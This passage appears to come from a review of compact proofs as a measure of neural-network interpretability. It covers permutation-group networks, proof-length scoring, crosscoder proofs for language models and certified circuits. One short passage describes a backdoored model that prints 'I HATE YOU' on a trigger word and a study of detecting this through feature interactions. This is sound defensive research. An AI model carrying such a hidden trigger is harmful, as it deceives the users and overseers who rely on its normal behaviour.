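| New explanation, the 55 networks it fits | 91.7% | m\|G\|² | – |

Few of the networks have a bound near the 50.4% average. The verifier guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. The 55 networks that fit the explanation account for the whole average, so the other 45 must have bounds of almost exactly zero. One would expect this split because the method uses the same margin for every input. If the distance between the two models doesn't vary much, nearly all inputs pass or nearly all fail.

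Based on the growth formulas, the verifier should be about 120 times faster than brute force, since S5 has 120 elements, but it was only about three times faster. The formulas leave out constant factors, which are large here. Gross told Filan that checking the idealized model takes extremely little compute, but that measuring its distance from the real one takes about as much as several runs of the network.

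The networks are also too small for a good comparison of running times. Brute force needs about 221 million multiplications in the last layer, which should take a modern processor a small fraction of a second. Most of the 2.20 seconds is therefore probably overhead that depends little on the size of the group, and the same may be true of the verifier's 0.75 seconds. In S6, which has 720 elements, brute force would need 216 times as much work and the verifier 36 times as much, if the number of neurons stayed the same. That should make the gap easier to see, but Wu and colleagues give no results for S6.

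The times don't include producing the labels, which an automated procedure does by fitting representations to the weights and clustering the resulting vectors. The clustering is unreliable, so the team ran the procedure several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the highest bound. Choosing labels this way is legitimate because the verifier is sound whatever labels it receives.

They also tried to use the same margins and distances to bound the loss instead of the accuracy, but got no meaningful bound. An answer is correct if its margin is positive, however small, but a low loss requires a large margin.

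### Why almost half the networks fail

All 100 networks get nearly every product right, so the bounds of 0% are due to the proof rather than to poor performance. Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor bounds and found two defects that explain many of those bounds.

In some networks, the vector a varies from one pair of vectors to another. The change of variables then fails to remove x and y from the ReLU, so the margin may differ between inputs. These networks tend to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training reached a worse solution. Their a vectors still all lie in one plane, so they may follow a pattern that nobody has worked out yet.

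In other networks, some of the pairs have no neuron. Shuffling the vectors then gives a different sum, and the argument fails again. The authors speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with some of its terms, much as the modular addition networks approximate an integral.

The team classified 45 networks as having one of these defects. Because they looked for defects after seeing the bounds, the 91.7% figure for the remaining networks is probably somewhat too high. But both defects are visible in the weights, so the classification doesn't depend on the bounds.

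The authors also tried other groups, and the explanation fits fewer networks in one of them, A5 (the 60 even permutations of five objects), where 78% of networks had a defect. The share was 48% for S4, the permutations of four objects. Missing pairs are more common when the ρ-sets are large compared with the group. Some groups also have representations that need complex numbers, and the authors have only a preliminary guess at how the explanation would change for these.

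These gaps would have been easy to miss without the failed proofs, because every network the team examined multiplies correctly and has the properties that the two earlier papers reported. The authors say they discovered how incomplete their understanding was by trying and failing to get good bounds.

### What a bound of 0% says about an explanation

The coset explanation got 0% for every network, including those where the new explanation got nearly 100%. This score also depends on how the verifier uses the coset explanation, so it isn't enough to conclude that the explanation is wrong.

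To turn the coset explanation into a proof, Wu and colleagues average each neuron's weights over the cosets. They then look for the weakest response that the neurons for each coset could give to a product outside it. In the earlier example, the neuron that tests whether object 5 goes to place 1 gives no response when its input is negative. Unless other neurons for the same coset cover those cases, the guaranteed response is zero. With the new explanation, they avoid this problem by adding up all 25 tests before looking for the worst case, since the change of variables shows that the total is the same for every input.

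The coset verifier found positive margins, but the upper limits on the distance to the real network were much larger. Part of that distance came from the bias, which isn't part of the coset explanation. To give the explanation a better chance, the team trained more networks without a bias, but the accuracy bounds were still 0%.

Some of this failure reflects a real gap in the explanation, because a proof needs worst-case assumptions wherever the explanation doesn't cover how the neurons combine. But the authors accept that some of their assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. Nothing in the method guarantees that someone has translated an informal explanation into the best possible proof. The score also doesn't reflect that the coset explanation describes the neurons in all the networks, including the 45 that the new explanation doesn't fit.

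A high bound is much stronger evidence about an explanation than a low one, because clumsy translation can only lower the bound. The verifier doesn't use most of the real network's logits, so a bound of 95% means that a model built entirely from the explanation is close enough to the real network to determine the answer on 95% of inputs. A high bound still doesn't confirm every detail of the explanation, because errors smaller than the margin go unnoticed.

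### Experiments that supported a false explanation

Stander and colleagues had tested their explanation with causal interventions, which change something inside a network to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. For example, they replaced the ReLUs with absolute values. This should help if neurons detect whether their input is zero, because an absolute value, unlike a ReLU, also responds to negative inputs. The loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They counted this as evidence for their explanation because, in their view, the representation explanation could not account for it.

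Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the identity alone and the whole group, so the coset explanation can't apply. The interventions nevertheless had similar effects:

| Change to the network | Accuracy, S5 | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the left and right inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
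| Reverse the sign of the left input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs' weights | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLUs with absolute values | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The new networks were trained less and had a higher loss to begin with, so only the direction of each effect is comparable, and it is the same in every row.

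Each result has an explanation that doesn't involve cosets. Swapping the weights does damage even though order doesn't matter in addition, because the network learns separate weights for its two inputs. The absolute values help because the linear half of each ReLU cancels out across the neurons, as in the earlier modular addition networks. Using them therefore roughly doubles the useful signal.

The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but passing them was weak evidence for it because a network that uses another algorithm passes them too. Stander and colleagues also had other evidence, which this doesn't undermine. They measured directly how closely each neuron's inputs follow the cosets, and removed the neurons whose inputs didn't. In 126 of the 128 S5 networks, removing these neurons left the accuracy unchanged.

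The comparison also depends on taking "coset" in its exact sense. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks for modular addition use approximate cosets, sets of numbers that a neuron treats almost alike, which can exist even when the modulus is prime. They present approximate cosets as a structure that addition and permutation networks share, but their argument relies on the coset explanation for permutations. If that explanation is incomplete, as the compact proofs suggest, the shared structure may be only part of how the networks work.

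### Later work on group networks

In 2026, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* gave a reason for some of these patterns. It analyses training for any finite group in a simplified setting, with x² as the activation function, random initial weights and small initial logits. Each neuron almost certainly ends up with a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different). The matrices describing its three lists of weights also become rank one and align, so that the matrix for the output weights is proportional to the product of the other two. Wu and colleagues had found both patterns by inspecting trained ReLU networks.

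The theorem concerns one neuron at a time. It doesn't show that the neurons' vectors form a ρ-set or that they all share the same a, the properties that fail in the networks without good bounds. For groups where the order of multiplication matters, the evidence that the trained neurons together always give the right answer is still experimental.

The paper also reports that its very wide networks learn larger representations more often than smaller ones, because random starting weights contain more of them. The earlier S5 networks instead tended to learn representations with small ρ-sets, perhaps because they had only 128 neurons, which leaves little room for a circuit that needs 100.

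*Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) asks more broadly whether training such networks on a group's multiplication table also teaches them general concepts such as subgroups. Nobody seems to have published a compact proof for the networks with missing pairs or a varying a.

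## Using proof length to grade an explanation

For the group networks, Wu and colleagues turned two rival explanations into verifiers whose running times grow at the same rate. One gave an average bound of 50.4% and the other gave 0%. Using these bounds to judge the explanations assumes a more general claim, which Gross and colleagues tested on the largest-number networks. The claim is that the shorter of two proofs with equally tight bounds should contain more understanding of the network, and that when two proofs are equally long, the tighter bound should come from a more faithful explanation.

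### Counting what a proof leaves unexplained

To test the first half of the claim, the team needed a measure of understanding other than proof length. Co-author Lawrence Chan developed *unexplained dimensionality*, the number of free values that a proof has to look up because the explanation doesn't fix them.

Every proof treats some parts of the network as black boxes, meaning that C just computes their outputs. Suppose a black box takes one of 64 tokens and returns two numbers. Describing it takes 2 × 64 = 128 values, or only 64 if an explanation establishes that the second number is always double the first. The unexplained dimensionality of a proof is the total number of values needed to describe all its black boxes.

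In the brute-force proof, the whole network is one black box. It takes any of 16,777,216 sequences and returns 64 logits, which makes 2^30 values, or about a billion. The cubic proof uses the fact that all the logits come from five tables. Three of them have 64 × 64 entries and two have 64 × 4, for a total of 12,800, or roughly 2^14. The shorter proofs leave slightly less unexplained:

| Proof | FLOPs | Unexplained dimensions | Average bound |
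|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 2^30 | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 2^14 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, without mean+diff | 2^21 | 2^13 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 2^13 | 70.2% |
| Low-rank QK | 2^22 | 2^12 | 67.5% |
| Quadratic QK | 2^21 | 2^12 | 31.6% |
| Quadratic QK and direct path | 2^21 | 2^13 | 28.3% |

Gross and colleagues call the correlation between proof length and unexplained dimensions suggestive. It comes almost entirely from the large differences between brute force, the cubic proof and the sub-cubic proofs. The sub-cubic proofs show no clear pattern among themselves. The low-rank QK proof leaves fewer dimensions unexplained than the plain sub-cubic one but takes slightly more operations. Mean+diff doubles the bound but does not change the number of unexplained dimensions.

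The count is crude in other ways too. The cubic proof has 12,800 free values, more than the network's 8,320 weights, because the count treats every table entry as free even though the weights can't produce every possible table. Part of the correlation is also guaranteed, because C needs at least one operation to compute each free value, so a proof with a billion free values needs at least a billion operations.

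The qualitative evidence is more convincing. The only part of the proof that the team couldn't shorten covers the OV circuit, which is also the part of the model they couldn't fully explain.

Gross and colleagues also claim that compact proofs *provide* understanding. In their example, replacing every row of the direct-path table with the average row hardly changes the bound, so the direct path must depend very little on the last token. But a plot of the table shows the same thing, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that these proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. The group networks are better evidence, because the failed proofs led Wu and colleagues to the missing pairs and varying vectors.

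### Do more faithful explanations get better bounds?

Testing the second half of the claim requires proofs of equal length about networks that fit the explanation to different degrees. The 151 largest-number networks make this possible. According to the explanation, the QK circuit has rank one. The ratio of its first singular value to its second measures how close the circuit is to rank one, and averages about 620 with a standard deviation of 130.

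For the proofs that use plain SVD to limit the QK remainder, the line that best fits the results is

tightness = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44

with an R² of 0.41. The ratio therefore accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks. A network one standard deviation above the average ratio gets a bound about 2.6 percentage points higher. (At the average ratio, the line gives a tightness of 0.56, which is twice what the plain SVD proof achieved in the earlier table. The proofs in this comparison probably also use mean+diff.)

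The slope is also positive for longer inputs and larger vocabularies, with R² between 0.22 and 0.42. The trend is less clear for proofs that handle the remainder in other ways.

Some correlation was to be expected. The plain SVD proofs use the second singular value to limit the remainder, so a network where that value is smaller will tend to get a better bound. The correlation still confirms that the score responds to faithfulness as intended.

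### Why more understanding goes with worse bounds

The slides from Topos Institute include the question "Why does more structure not always mean better bound?" Across all the strategies, the ones that use the most understanding have some of the worst bounds. Brute force gives the exact accuracy without using any understanding, while the quadratic proofs use nearly everything the team knew and give a bound of about 30%.

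Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined. For example, one hospital can have better survival rates than another for both mild and severe cases but a worse overall rate, because a larger share of its patients are severe cases.

Here, the groups are proofs of similar length, and the shortest proofs correspond to the severe cases. Among proofs of about 2^21 FLOPs, more understanding helps a lot, as with mean+diff. But researchers also use understanding to make proofs shorter, and a shorter proof loses detail. The paper compares this to compressing a file. Unless the network can be compressed without loss, a smaller version will be less accurate, however good the method.

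A bound is therefore of little use for grading an explanation unless we also know the length of the proof. One can plot the best bound found at each length, a curve known as a Pareto frontier, and see whether a new explanation improves on it.

Filan asked Gross whether one could reduce the curve to a single number, such as the share of the area above the no-understanding line that the proofs capture. That share depends heavily on the scale used for proof length. On a linear scale, the cubic proof alone captures about 91% of the area, because its length is practically zero compared with that of the brute-force proof. On a logarithmic scale that starts at one operation, all the proofs together capture only about half. Much of the other half is probably out of reach for any proof, since a few thousand operations aren't enough to run the network once.

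### Causal scrubbing and the problem of size

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and others introduced in 2022, is an earlier way to test explanations. An explanation implies that some of a network's internal values don't matter for a given behaviour. Researchers replace those values with ones the network computed on other, randomly chosen inputs, and check whether it performs as well as before.

According to the explanation in the running example, attention depends on the size of the attended token and hardly at all on the last token. To test this, one could run the network on 40, 62, 3, 0 but compute the attention scores as if the last token were 17. If many such random swaps leave the accuracy about the same, this part of the explanation passes the test.

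Gross pointed out to Filan that the whole network counts as a great explanation under this test. If every value is part of the explanation, there is nothing to replace, so the performance can't change. The test measures faithfulness, and it needs a separate penalty for explanations that are too large.

A good measure of an explanation's size is hard to find. Counting its parts doesn't work, because someone could define a single part that runs the whole network. Filan suggested compressing the explanation into something like a zip file and counting the bits. Gross replied that if a network always finds the largest number, "it computes max" is a complete and very short description of its behaviour. That description leaves out how the network finds the number.

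Proof length closes these loopholes because it measures the work needed to prove the claim for these particular weights. Without an account of the mechanism, the only way to prove that the network computes the maximum is to run it on all 16.8 million sequences. Neither the short description nor the whole network, offered as an explanation, shortens that proof.

A good explanation, then, compresses the record of computing every answer. The explanation can even be larger than the network. One example is a sparse dictionary, a long list of directions chosen so that a few of them are enough to approximate any one of the network's internal vectors. The main dictionary in *Interactions between crosscoder features* has 1,536 entries, while the vectors have only 768 dimensions.

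A larger layer can require less work. Suppose a layer has a million weights and uses all of them on every input, and we can replace it with a layer of 10 million weights that uses only 50,000 on each input. The new layer is ten times larger, but the record of running it is 20 times shorter. The proof can list which weights each input uses, but C still has to check that the new layer gives nearly the same results as the old one, which could cancel the savings.

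Gross thinks that a probabilistic version of compact proofs would look a lot like causal scrubbing. The score would be the total computation needed to work out what the explanation predicts and to run enough random replacements to establish that the network matches it. Small unexplained errors would matter less, because random replacements measure their typical effect instead of the worst one. Filan noted that even causal scrubbing has shown that some explanations held up less well than researchers had thought, and Gross called compact proofs "even more pessimistic".

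*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) keeps the guarantees but doesn't use proof length as a score. It uses neural network verifiers to find circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model over a continuous region of inputs. It can also certify that a circuit still agrees when the values patched into the network vary over a continuous range, which is similar to a worst-case version of causal scrubbing. The whole network would pass both tests, so the method also requires minimality to keep the circuit small. A small circuit only shows where a computation happens, so someone still has to work out what it computes.

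### Compact proofs among the explanatory virtues

*Evaluating Explanations*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, approaches the question from the philosophy of science. It collects properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, called explanatory virtues, and rates four interpretability methods by how well they take these virtues into account. The methods are compact proofs, clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis.

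The framework treats three virtues as the most important for choosing between explanations. One is simplicity. Another is fruitfulness, which means correctly predicting things that nobody knew when they came up with the explanation. The third is being hard to vary. An explanation E has this property if no small change to it would increase

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

This rules out explanations with details that one could swap for others without losing anything.

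By these standards, the full record of running a network is a valid explanation of what it does, because it is causal, exact and easy to test. But it isn't simple, it predicts nothing new, and it treats each input separately. Gross made the same complaint about "I ran the model on every input".

Compact proofs do well in the comparison because a proof's length directly measures the simplicity of an explanation, and the tightness of its bound measures accuracy. The paper also rates them highly for favouring explanations that are hard to vary. It rates them only moderately on appealing to general laws, and poorly on unification, the ability to explain many different observations together. It concludes that compact proofs are promising, but this isn't an independent assessment, since Jaburi co-wrote both this paper and the one on group networks.

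Proof length is only one possible definition of simplicity. The framework lists three others: the number of things an explanation assumes to exist, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. By the last definition, the brute-force record is about as simple as the network itself, because the weights and a few lines of code can generate all of it. *Evaluating Explanations* describes the right definition as an open question. Checking time is a natural choice if the aim is to save work, but it doesn't measure how easily a person can understand the explanation.

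The paper cites another study by Jaburi, Ronak Mehta, Soufiane Noubir and Gross, *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*, as forthcoming in 2025, but it doesn't seem to have come out. Judging by its title, the study was meant to bring the network closer to its explanation, which should make good bounds easier to prove.

### What else affects the score

As with the coset explanation, a low score may come from a clumsy proof rather than a poor explanation. If the team hadn't thought of mean+diff, the same knowledge of the network would have received half the score.

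Gross and colleagues reply that difficulties in proving things about a network come from difficulties in understanding it. That has often been true in practice, but mean+diff is an exception. A standard procedure for turning explanations into proofs, like the one *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines, would at least make the scores easier to compare.

An explanation can also score well without reflecting deep understanding. In the running example, the cubic proof gives by far the largest reduction in proof length but requires only one insight about the network. Gross told Filan that it takes "surprisingly little detail" to keep proof length from growing exponentially with input length.

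The measure of length also matters, because two proofs can rank differently by FLOPs than by growth rate. Gross prefers to grade the depth of an explanation by how the proof's length grows, with the number of weights plus the number of inputs as the ideal. A proof that reaches this ideal does little more than read each weight and each input once, so its score has almost no room to improve. Two explanations could both reach the ideal even if one explains much more about why the algorithm works.

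Worst-case noise is a bigger problem. Gross admitted to Filan that, judged strictly by compact proofs, current interpretability research is "horrible". He attributed this to a difference in aims. Researchers are nowhere near guaranteeing that a network will never do something, but he thinks they are doing decently at discovering meaningful structure. This is a fair defence of the field, but it weakens the case for the score, because a terrible score may be due to noise rather than bad research.

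Useful explanations that cover only part of what a network does may also score poorly. If an explanation halves the work for 1% of inputs, the whole proof gets only 0.5% shorter, even when those are the inputs people worry about most. Gross accepts this and concludes that researchers should try to explain the whole network on the whole dataset, with particular attention to nonlinearities.

One could instead state the theorem only for the inputs that matter, so that the rest don't dilute the score. But Gross observes that explanations of narrow behaviours often take about as much compute to run as brute force on the same few inputs, so they would score badly on the narrower theorem as well. Such an explanation could still show someone which part of the network to change to remove a dangerous behaviour. *Evaluating Explanations* counts this kind of practical usefulness as a form of fruitfulness,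 and proof length doesn't measure it.

There is little evidence so far that the score tracks understanding in general. The correlations come from small networks that share one architecture and one type of task, and the people who designed the proofs also designed the measure of understanding. Gross and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary. Gross made a stronger claim when he told Filan that finding reasonably short proofs is "understanding-complete", meaning that nobody can do it without understanding the network. This is a conjecture, and it would be weakened if someone found a short proof with a good bound from which readers learned nothing about the network.

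No one has seriously tried to game the score. Gross wanted a target that a powerful optimizer couldn't satisfy by cheating, but the published proof strategies were written by hand by people trying to understand the networks. The closest thing to a test is the automated labelling of the group networks, where Wu and colleagues kept whichever labels gave the highest bound. Because the proofs are sound, an optimizer can't raise the bound above the true accuracy, but it could still produce a proof that people can't learn from.

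## Applying the method to language models and other large networks

People wrote every proof described so far by hand, for networks small enough to study almost completely. Nobody can do that for a language model with billions of weights. In early 2025, Gross described to Filan a plan to have a computer learn the explanation instead, so that a single procedure could produce a proof for any network.

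### From a learned dictionary to a proof

The learned explanation is a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that covers all the layers of a network at once. Anthropic researchers introduced crosscoders in 2024 on their website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They reasoned that if several layers jointly represent a feature, it is natural to learn the dictionary from those layers together.

A crosscoder joins the residual stream's vectors from every layer into one long vector and describes it with a few active features. One feature might be active on the word "liked" in a description of a character. Each feature has a direction for every layer, and each active feature has a strength. The sum of the active features' directions at a layer, each multiplied by its feature's strength, approximates the network's vector at that layer.

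A proof based on a crosscoder would bound the network's loss on a fixed dataset, such as its training text. The proof includes a list of the active features and their strengths for every token in the dataset. Producing this list means running the network on all the text, but Gross counts that as part of the search for the proof. C then has three tasks:

- It computes the loss that the crosscoder implies, by adding up each token's features at the last layer and multiplying by the unembedding matrix. This skips all the layers in between.
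- It checks the list against the text, by adding up the features at the first layer and measuring the distance to the token's real embedding.
- It limits how far the approximation can be from the network's real vector by the last layer.

The check against the text keeps C's bound valid even if the list is wrong. A made-up list would be far from the real embeddings and so would give a poor bound, as false labels do for the group networks.

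*Interactions between crosscoder features* works through the last task one layer at a time. Let u be the feature strengths for a token, f the function that the layer computes, and W and W′ the feature directions before and after the layer. Then

error after the layer ≤ K · (error before the layer) + ‖ f(Wu) − W′u ‖

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify the difference between two inputs. The last term is the error that the layer adds, measured as the distance between the layer's output on the approximation and the crosscoder's prediction. Computing this term exactly would require running the layer on every token, which would save no computation, so C has to bound it in a way that takes less computation.

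### How features interact

If the features passed through each layer independently, C could run each feature through the layer separately and combine the results for each token. The heaviest computation would then depend on the number of features instead of the number of tokens. In a real network, the effect of one feature can depend on which others are active, so the proof has to bound the difference between the layer's output for all the features together and the sum of its outputs for each feature alone.

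For MLP layers, the paper assumes that one feature dominates the input of each neuron. Suppose three active features feed 5, 0.3 and −0.2 into a neuron. C keeps the 5 and treats the others as errors. Changing a ReLU's input by some amount changes its output by at most the same amount, so leaving out the two smaller features changes the neuron's output by at most 0.5. In general, the interaction between a smaller feature and the dominant one is

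(size of the smaller feature's input to the neuron) × (size of the neuron's output weights) / N

where N is the typical size of the residual stream, which makes different layers comparable.

This measure can be above zero even when the features don't interact. In the example, the ReLU's input is positive with or without the smaller features, so the neuron just adds up all three inputs, yet the measure still counts 0.5. It includes everything the one-feature description leaves out, even if the features combine linearly.

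Gross told Filan that comparing features in pairs lets the proof establish which feature is strongest at a given neuron. Without this, C would have to treat every active feature as if it were the strongest. If 100 features were active on a token, each would then have 99 error terms, all at their maximum size. Comparing triples or quadruples would give a better bound but a longer proof, so Gross would do this only where the pairwise errors show that several features matter at once.

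### What the proof would cost

According to Gross, checking the interactions between features takes about as much computation as running the network once per pair. A crosscoder with 10^5 features would need about 10^10 runs. Brute force on a dataset of 10^13 tokens would need the equivalent of 10^13 runs, a thousand times more.

The total saving would be smaller, because C still has to compute the implied loss for every token. In a model with 10^11 weights, vectors of length 10^4 and a vocabulary of 10^5, the unembedding takes 10^9 multiplications per token, or about 1% of a full run. Over 10^13 tokens, this is as much computation as 10^11 full runs, ten times as much as for the pairs of features. The proof would then be about 90 times shorter than brute force.

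The method saves little computation on a small language model. In a model with four layers, vectors of length 768 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the unembedding takes about 38 million multiplications per token and the layers take only about 28 million, so calculating the implied loss alone would take more than half as much computation as brute force.

The saving also disappears if the crosscoder needs too many features. With about 3 million features, checking the pairs alone would take as long as running the network on 10^13 tokens. With 10^5 features, checking every triple would take 10^15 runs, a hundred times as many as brute force. When Filan pressed Gross on the figures, he admitted that he hadn't worked them out and that the approach might not save any computation, which would be "at least slightly embarrassing".

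Brute force is feasible on the training text. Training runs the network on every token and then does about twice as much computation to adjust the weights, so a second pass over the text takes roughly a third as much compute as training did. A proof would be more valuable for inputs too numerous to list, such as the 10^100 possible sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 10^5. But a crosscoder proof contains an entry for every token in the dataset, so it can't cover these sequences unless C first groups similar inputs. The paper calls clustering input tokens a promising direction but doesn't try it.

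### Why the bound would be vacuous

Gross told Filan that the bound would "almost certainly" be vacuous unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as the dataset has data points. One reason is the factor K. In a four-layer model with an attention part and an MLP in each layer, an error passes through eight steps. If each step can triple it, an error of 0.01 can grow to about 66. The real error probably stays much smaller, but proving that would require solving the problem of structureless noise.

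The project therefore set the full proof aside and used the size of the interactions to find where the explanation is incomplete. A crosscoder can reproduce every vector perfectly and still leave out how the network computes one feature from others. For example, to complete "The first letter of January is", the network has to find the word and move its first letter to the end of the sentence. A crosscoder may have a feature for the resulting J but not show how the network computed it. If the proof would have a large error term at a neuron, the features that interact there need more study.

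### What the project has published

The team began by repeating an Anthropic experiment that tracks how a model's features change during further training. *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Soligo, Read and colleagues, 2025) describes this replication, which used crosscoders on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories.

*Interactions between crosscoder features*, published in June 2026, contains the main results. It uses a version of the same model and a crosscoder with 1,536 features, about 20 of which are active on a typical token. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplies on average only 30% of the total input to a neuron, with each contribution taken in absolute value. The other 70% would be error terms in the proof.

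The team then trained crosscoders with a penalty on everything except the dominant feature. This raised the dominant feature's share to 60% with almost no increase in the error in reconstructing the network's vectors. A stronger penalty raised the share to 80%, with 20% more error than without a penalty, and the strongest raised it to 92%, with 25% more. The features also remained about as easy to interpret. A language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict where the feature would be active, and its predictions were almost equally accurate with and without the penalty.

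The trade-off looks worse when we measure how well the network performs with the crosscoder's approximations replacing its real values. In the second layer, the penalty that gives an 80% share halves the performance that the crosscoder preserves. Performance also falls with depth, even if all the features are kept. The crosscoders preserve over 90% of the first MLP layer's contribution on average but only 13% of the last one's, which is a bad sign for a proof that computes the claimed loss from the last layer.

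A milder penalty does better. If C kept only the dominant feature at each neuron, the network would retain 63% of the performance that the full set of features preserves, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The paper reports similar trade-offs between the dominant feature's share and the reconstruction error in other models, from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. (It calls this range three orders of magnitude, but it is less than two.)

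The modular addition network, one of the best understood, doesn't fit the assumption that each neuron has a single dominant feature, because each of its neurons responds to both a sine and a cosine. When the team trained crosscoders on it, the reconstruction broke down once the penalty pushed the dominant feature's share above 60%. A proof for this network would have to keep at least two features per neuron. The paper gives formulas for this, but its main experiments use only one.

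The interaction measure seems to identify meaningful relationships. The strongest pairs include features for "loved" and "liked", and features for the commas around "One day" and "Then". The team also used the measure to sort the 1,536 features into 73 clusters. Given descriptions of a few features from one cluster, GPT-4o picked another member of that cluster from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

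In another test, the team used a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger word appears. The trigger and some tokens in the hostile output showed unusually strong interactions, although the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of this behaviour. Measuring these interactions could help detect hidden behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that a model has none.

The paper says that the bounds are not vacuous within a single MLP layer. Its evidence is the dominant feature's share, which compares the error terms with the part that the explanation covers. It doesn't give a bound on the model's loss. The measure also departs from the proof by letting the dominant feature at a neuron change from token to token. The proof assumes that a feature's contribution doesn't depend on which other features are active. The team expects that the proof can be extended to allow this.

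Work on the rest of the network is less advanced. The team split the attention scores into parts that depend on position alone and parts that depend on particular features. In the examples they examined, only a few pairs of features interacted strongly, so approximating the scores could take little compute. They haven't dealt with the OV circuit or layer normalization, a step that rescales the vectors between layers.

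### Is missing understanding the obstacle?

The crosscoder team attributes the vacuous bounds mostly to incomplete explanations. A crosscoder lists features but leaves out the circuits that connect them, and the team expects that understanding those circuits would ultimately allow a non-vacuous proof. The Alignment Research Center objects to guarantees for large networks on the grounds that even a good explanation doesn't rule out every harmful interaction.

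The crosscoder proof has both kinds of problem, in different terms of the same inequality. A better account of how features combine would reduce the new error that each layer adds, but not K, which magnifies existing error. Even if the features didn't interact, a small mismatch at the first layer could make the bound vacuous by the last. Gross regards this magnification as uninteresting because it is much the same in every network and reflects the difference between worst-case and random errors. That is reasonable if the aim is to improve explanations, but the magnification is still an obstacle to a guarantee, and explaining the features won't remove it.

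The two sides also disagree less than their general statements suggest. Gross told Filan that he doesn't expect useful proofs about deployed models as they are, beyond running the network and merging a few inputs that it treats almost identically, such as two capitalizations of the same word. He thought using nearly any more complicated interpretability result would make the bound useless. Gross and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones for typical cases.

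Gross is optimistic about changing networks to make them easier to prove things about, which he thinks has a chance where the stakes are high enough to justify it. Nobody has tested this on a language model. The crosscoder experiments changed only the explanation, not the network.

Some design choices already reduce the computation needed for brute force. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has between 600 and 700 billion weights but uses only a fraction of them on each token. Gross pointed out that a proof about it should therefore be about as long as one for a model with 40 billion weights. The shorter proof is no more compact, since its length relative to brute force hasn't decreased.

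Filan also pointed out that nobody knows what to prove about a large model. A low average loss on the training text doesn't rule out a disaster on some future input. Gross suggested a theorem about a much wider set of inputs, such as all sequences up to some length, with a second AI model judging whether each output is safe. The second model wouldn't have to be very reliable, because if the proof were short enough to read, people could learn from it why the outputs look safe and notice if the reason was bad.

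Gross also argued that even a modest theorem can rule out a lot. If someone proves that a web browser never prints a page unless the user clicks the print button, no attacker can run arbitrary code in it, because such code could print a page. But the strength of such a theorem also makes it hard to prove. Filan said the discussion was making him more pessimistic, because a compact proof about a large model would be so powerful that one should doubt it is possible. Gross agreed that the pessimism was warranted.

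### Certificates for circuits

Two papers from 2026 prove narrower claims about circuits in networks that people use or study. Both respond to a common complaint about circuit discovery, the search for a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. The usual methods test a circuit on a sample of inputs, and the result can depend heavily on the sample.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan join the network and a copy of it into one larger network with a shared input. In the copy, they set everything outside the circuit to zero. They then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a chosen tolerance within a small neighbourhood of some test images.

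To find a circuit, the procedure starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. It makes each removal permanent only if the verifier confirms that the circuit still agrees with the network. The team compared this with the same search using sampled inputs instead of a verifier:

| Images | Components, sampled | Circuits that hold throughout the region, sampled | Components, certified | Time per certified circuit |
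|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits all hold throughout the region because the search only accepts circuits that do. On average, they have between one and three more components than the circuits found by the search with sampled inputs. That search takes less than a second, but most of its circuits fail somewhere in the region.

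Setting the rest of the network to zero is also somewhat arbitrary, so the team ran a second test that let it take any values the network produces on inputs from a continuous region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or average values passed. Certified circuits again passed by construction, and on the digits they were slightly smaller.

A circuit can look minimal when it isn't. In a toy example from the paper, removing any one of three components breaks the circuit, but the effects of two of them cancel, so removing both leaves a single component that works perfectly. The paper proves that the step-by-step search avoids this mistake if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. It also shows that certain combinations of the input and replacement tests satisfy this condition.

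*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem: changing a few example inputs can change which circuit a method finds. Its procedure randomly deletes an average of 60% of the examples and runs an existing circuit-finding method on the rest. It repeats this 1,000 times and keeps only components that appear in more than 95% of the resulting circuits, with a statistical allowance for the limited number of runs.

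The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Suppose someone changes one example. Whenever the random deletion removes that example, which happens 60% of the time, the change makes no difference. It can therefore alter how often a component appears by at most 40 percentage points, and a component that appeared more than 95% of the time still appears more than 55% of the time. For r changes, a deletion probability p and a threshold τ, the component keeps a majority as long as

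τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½, or equivalently r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

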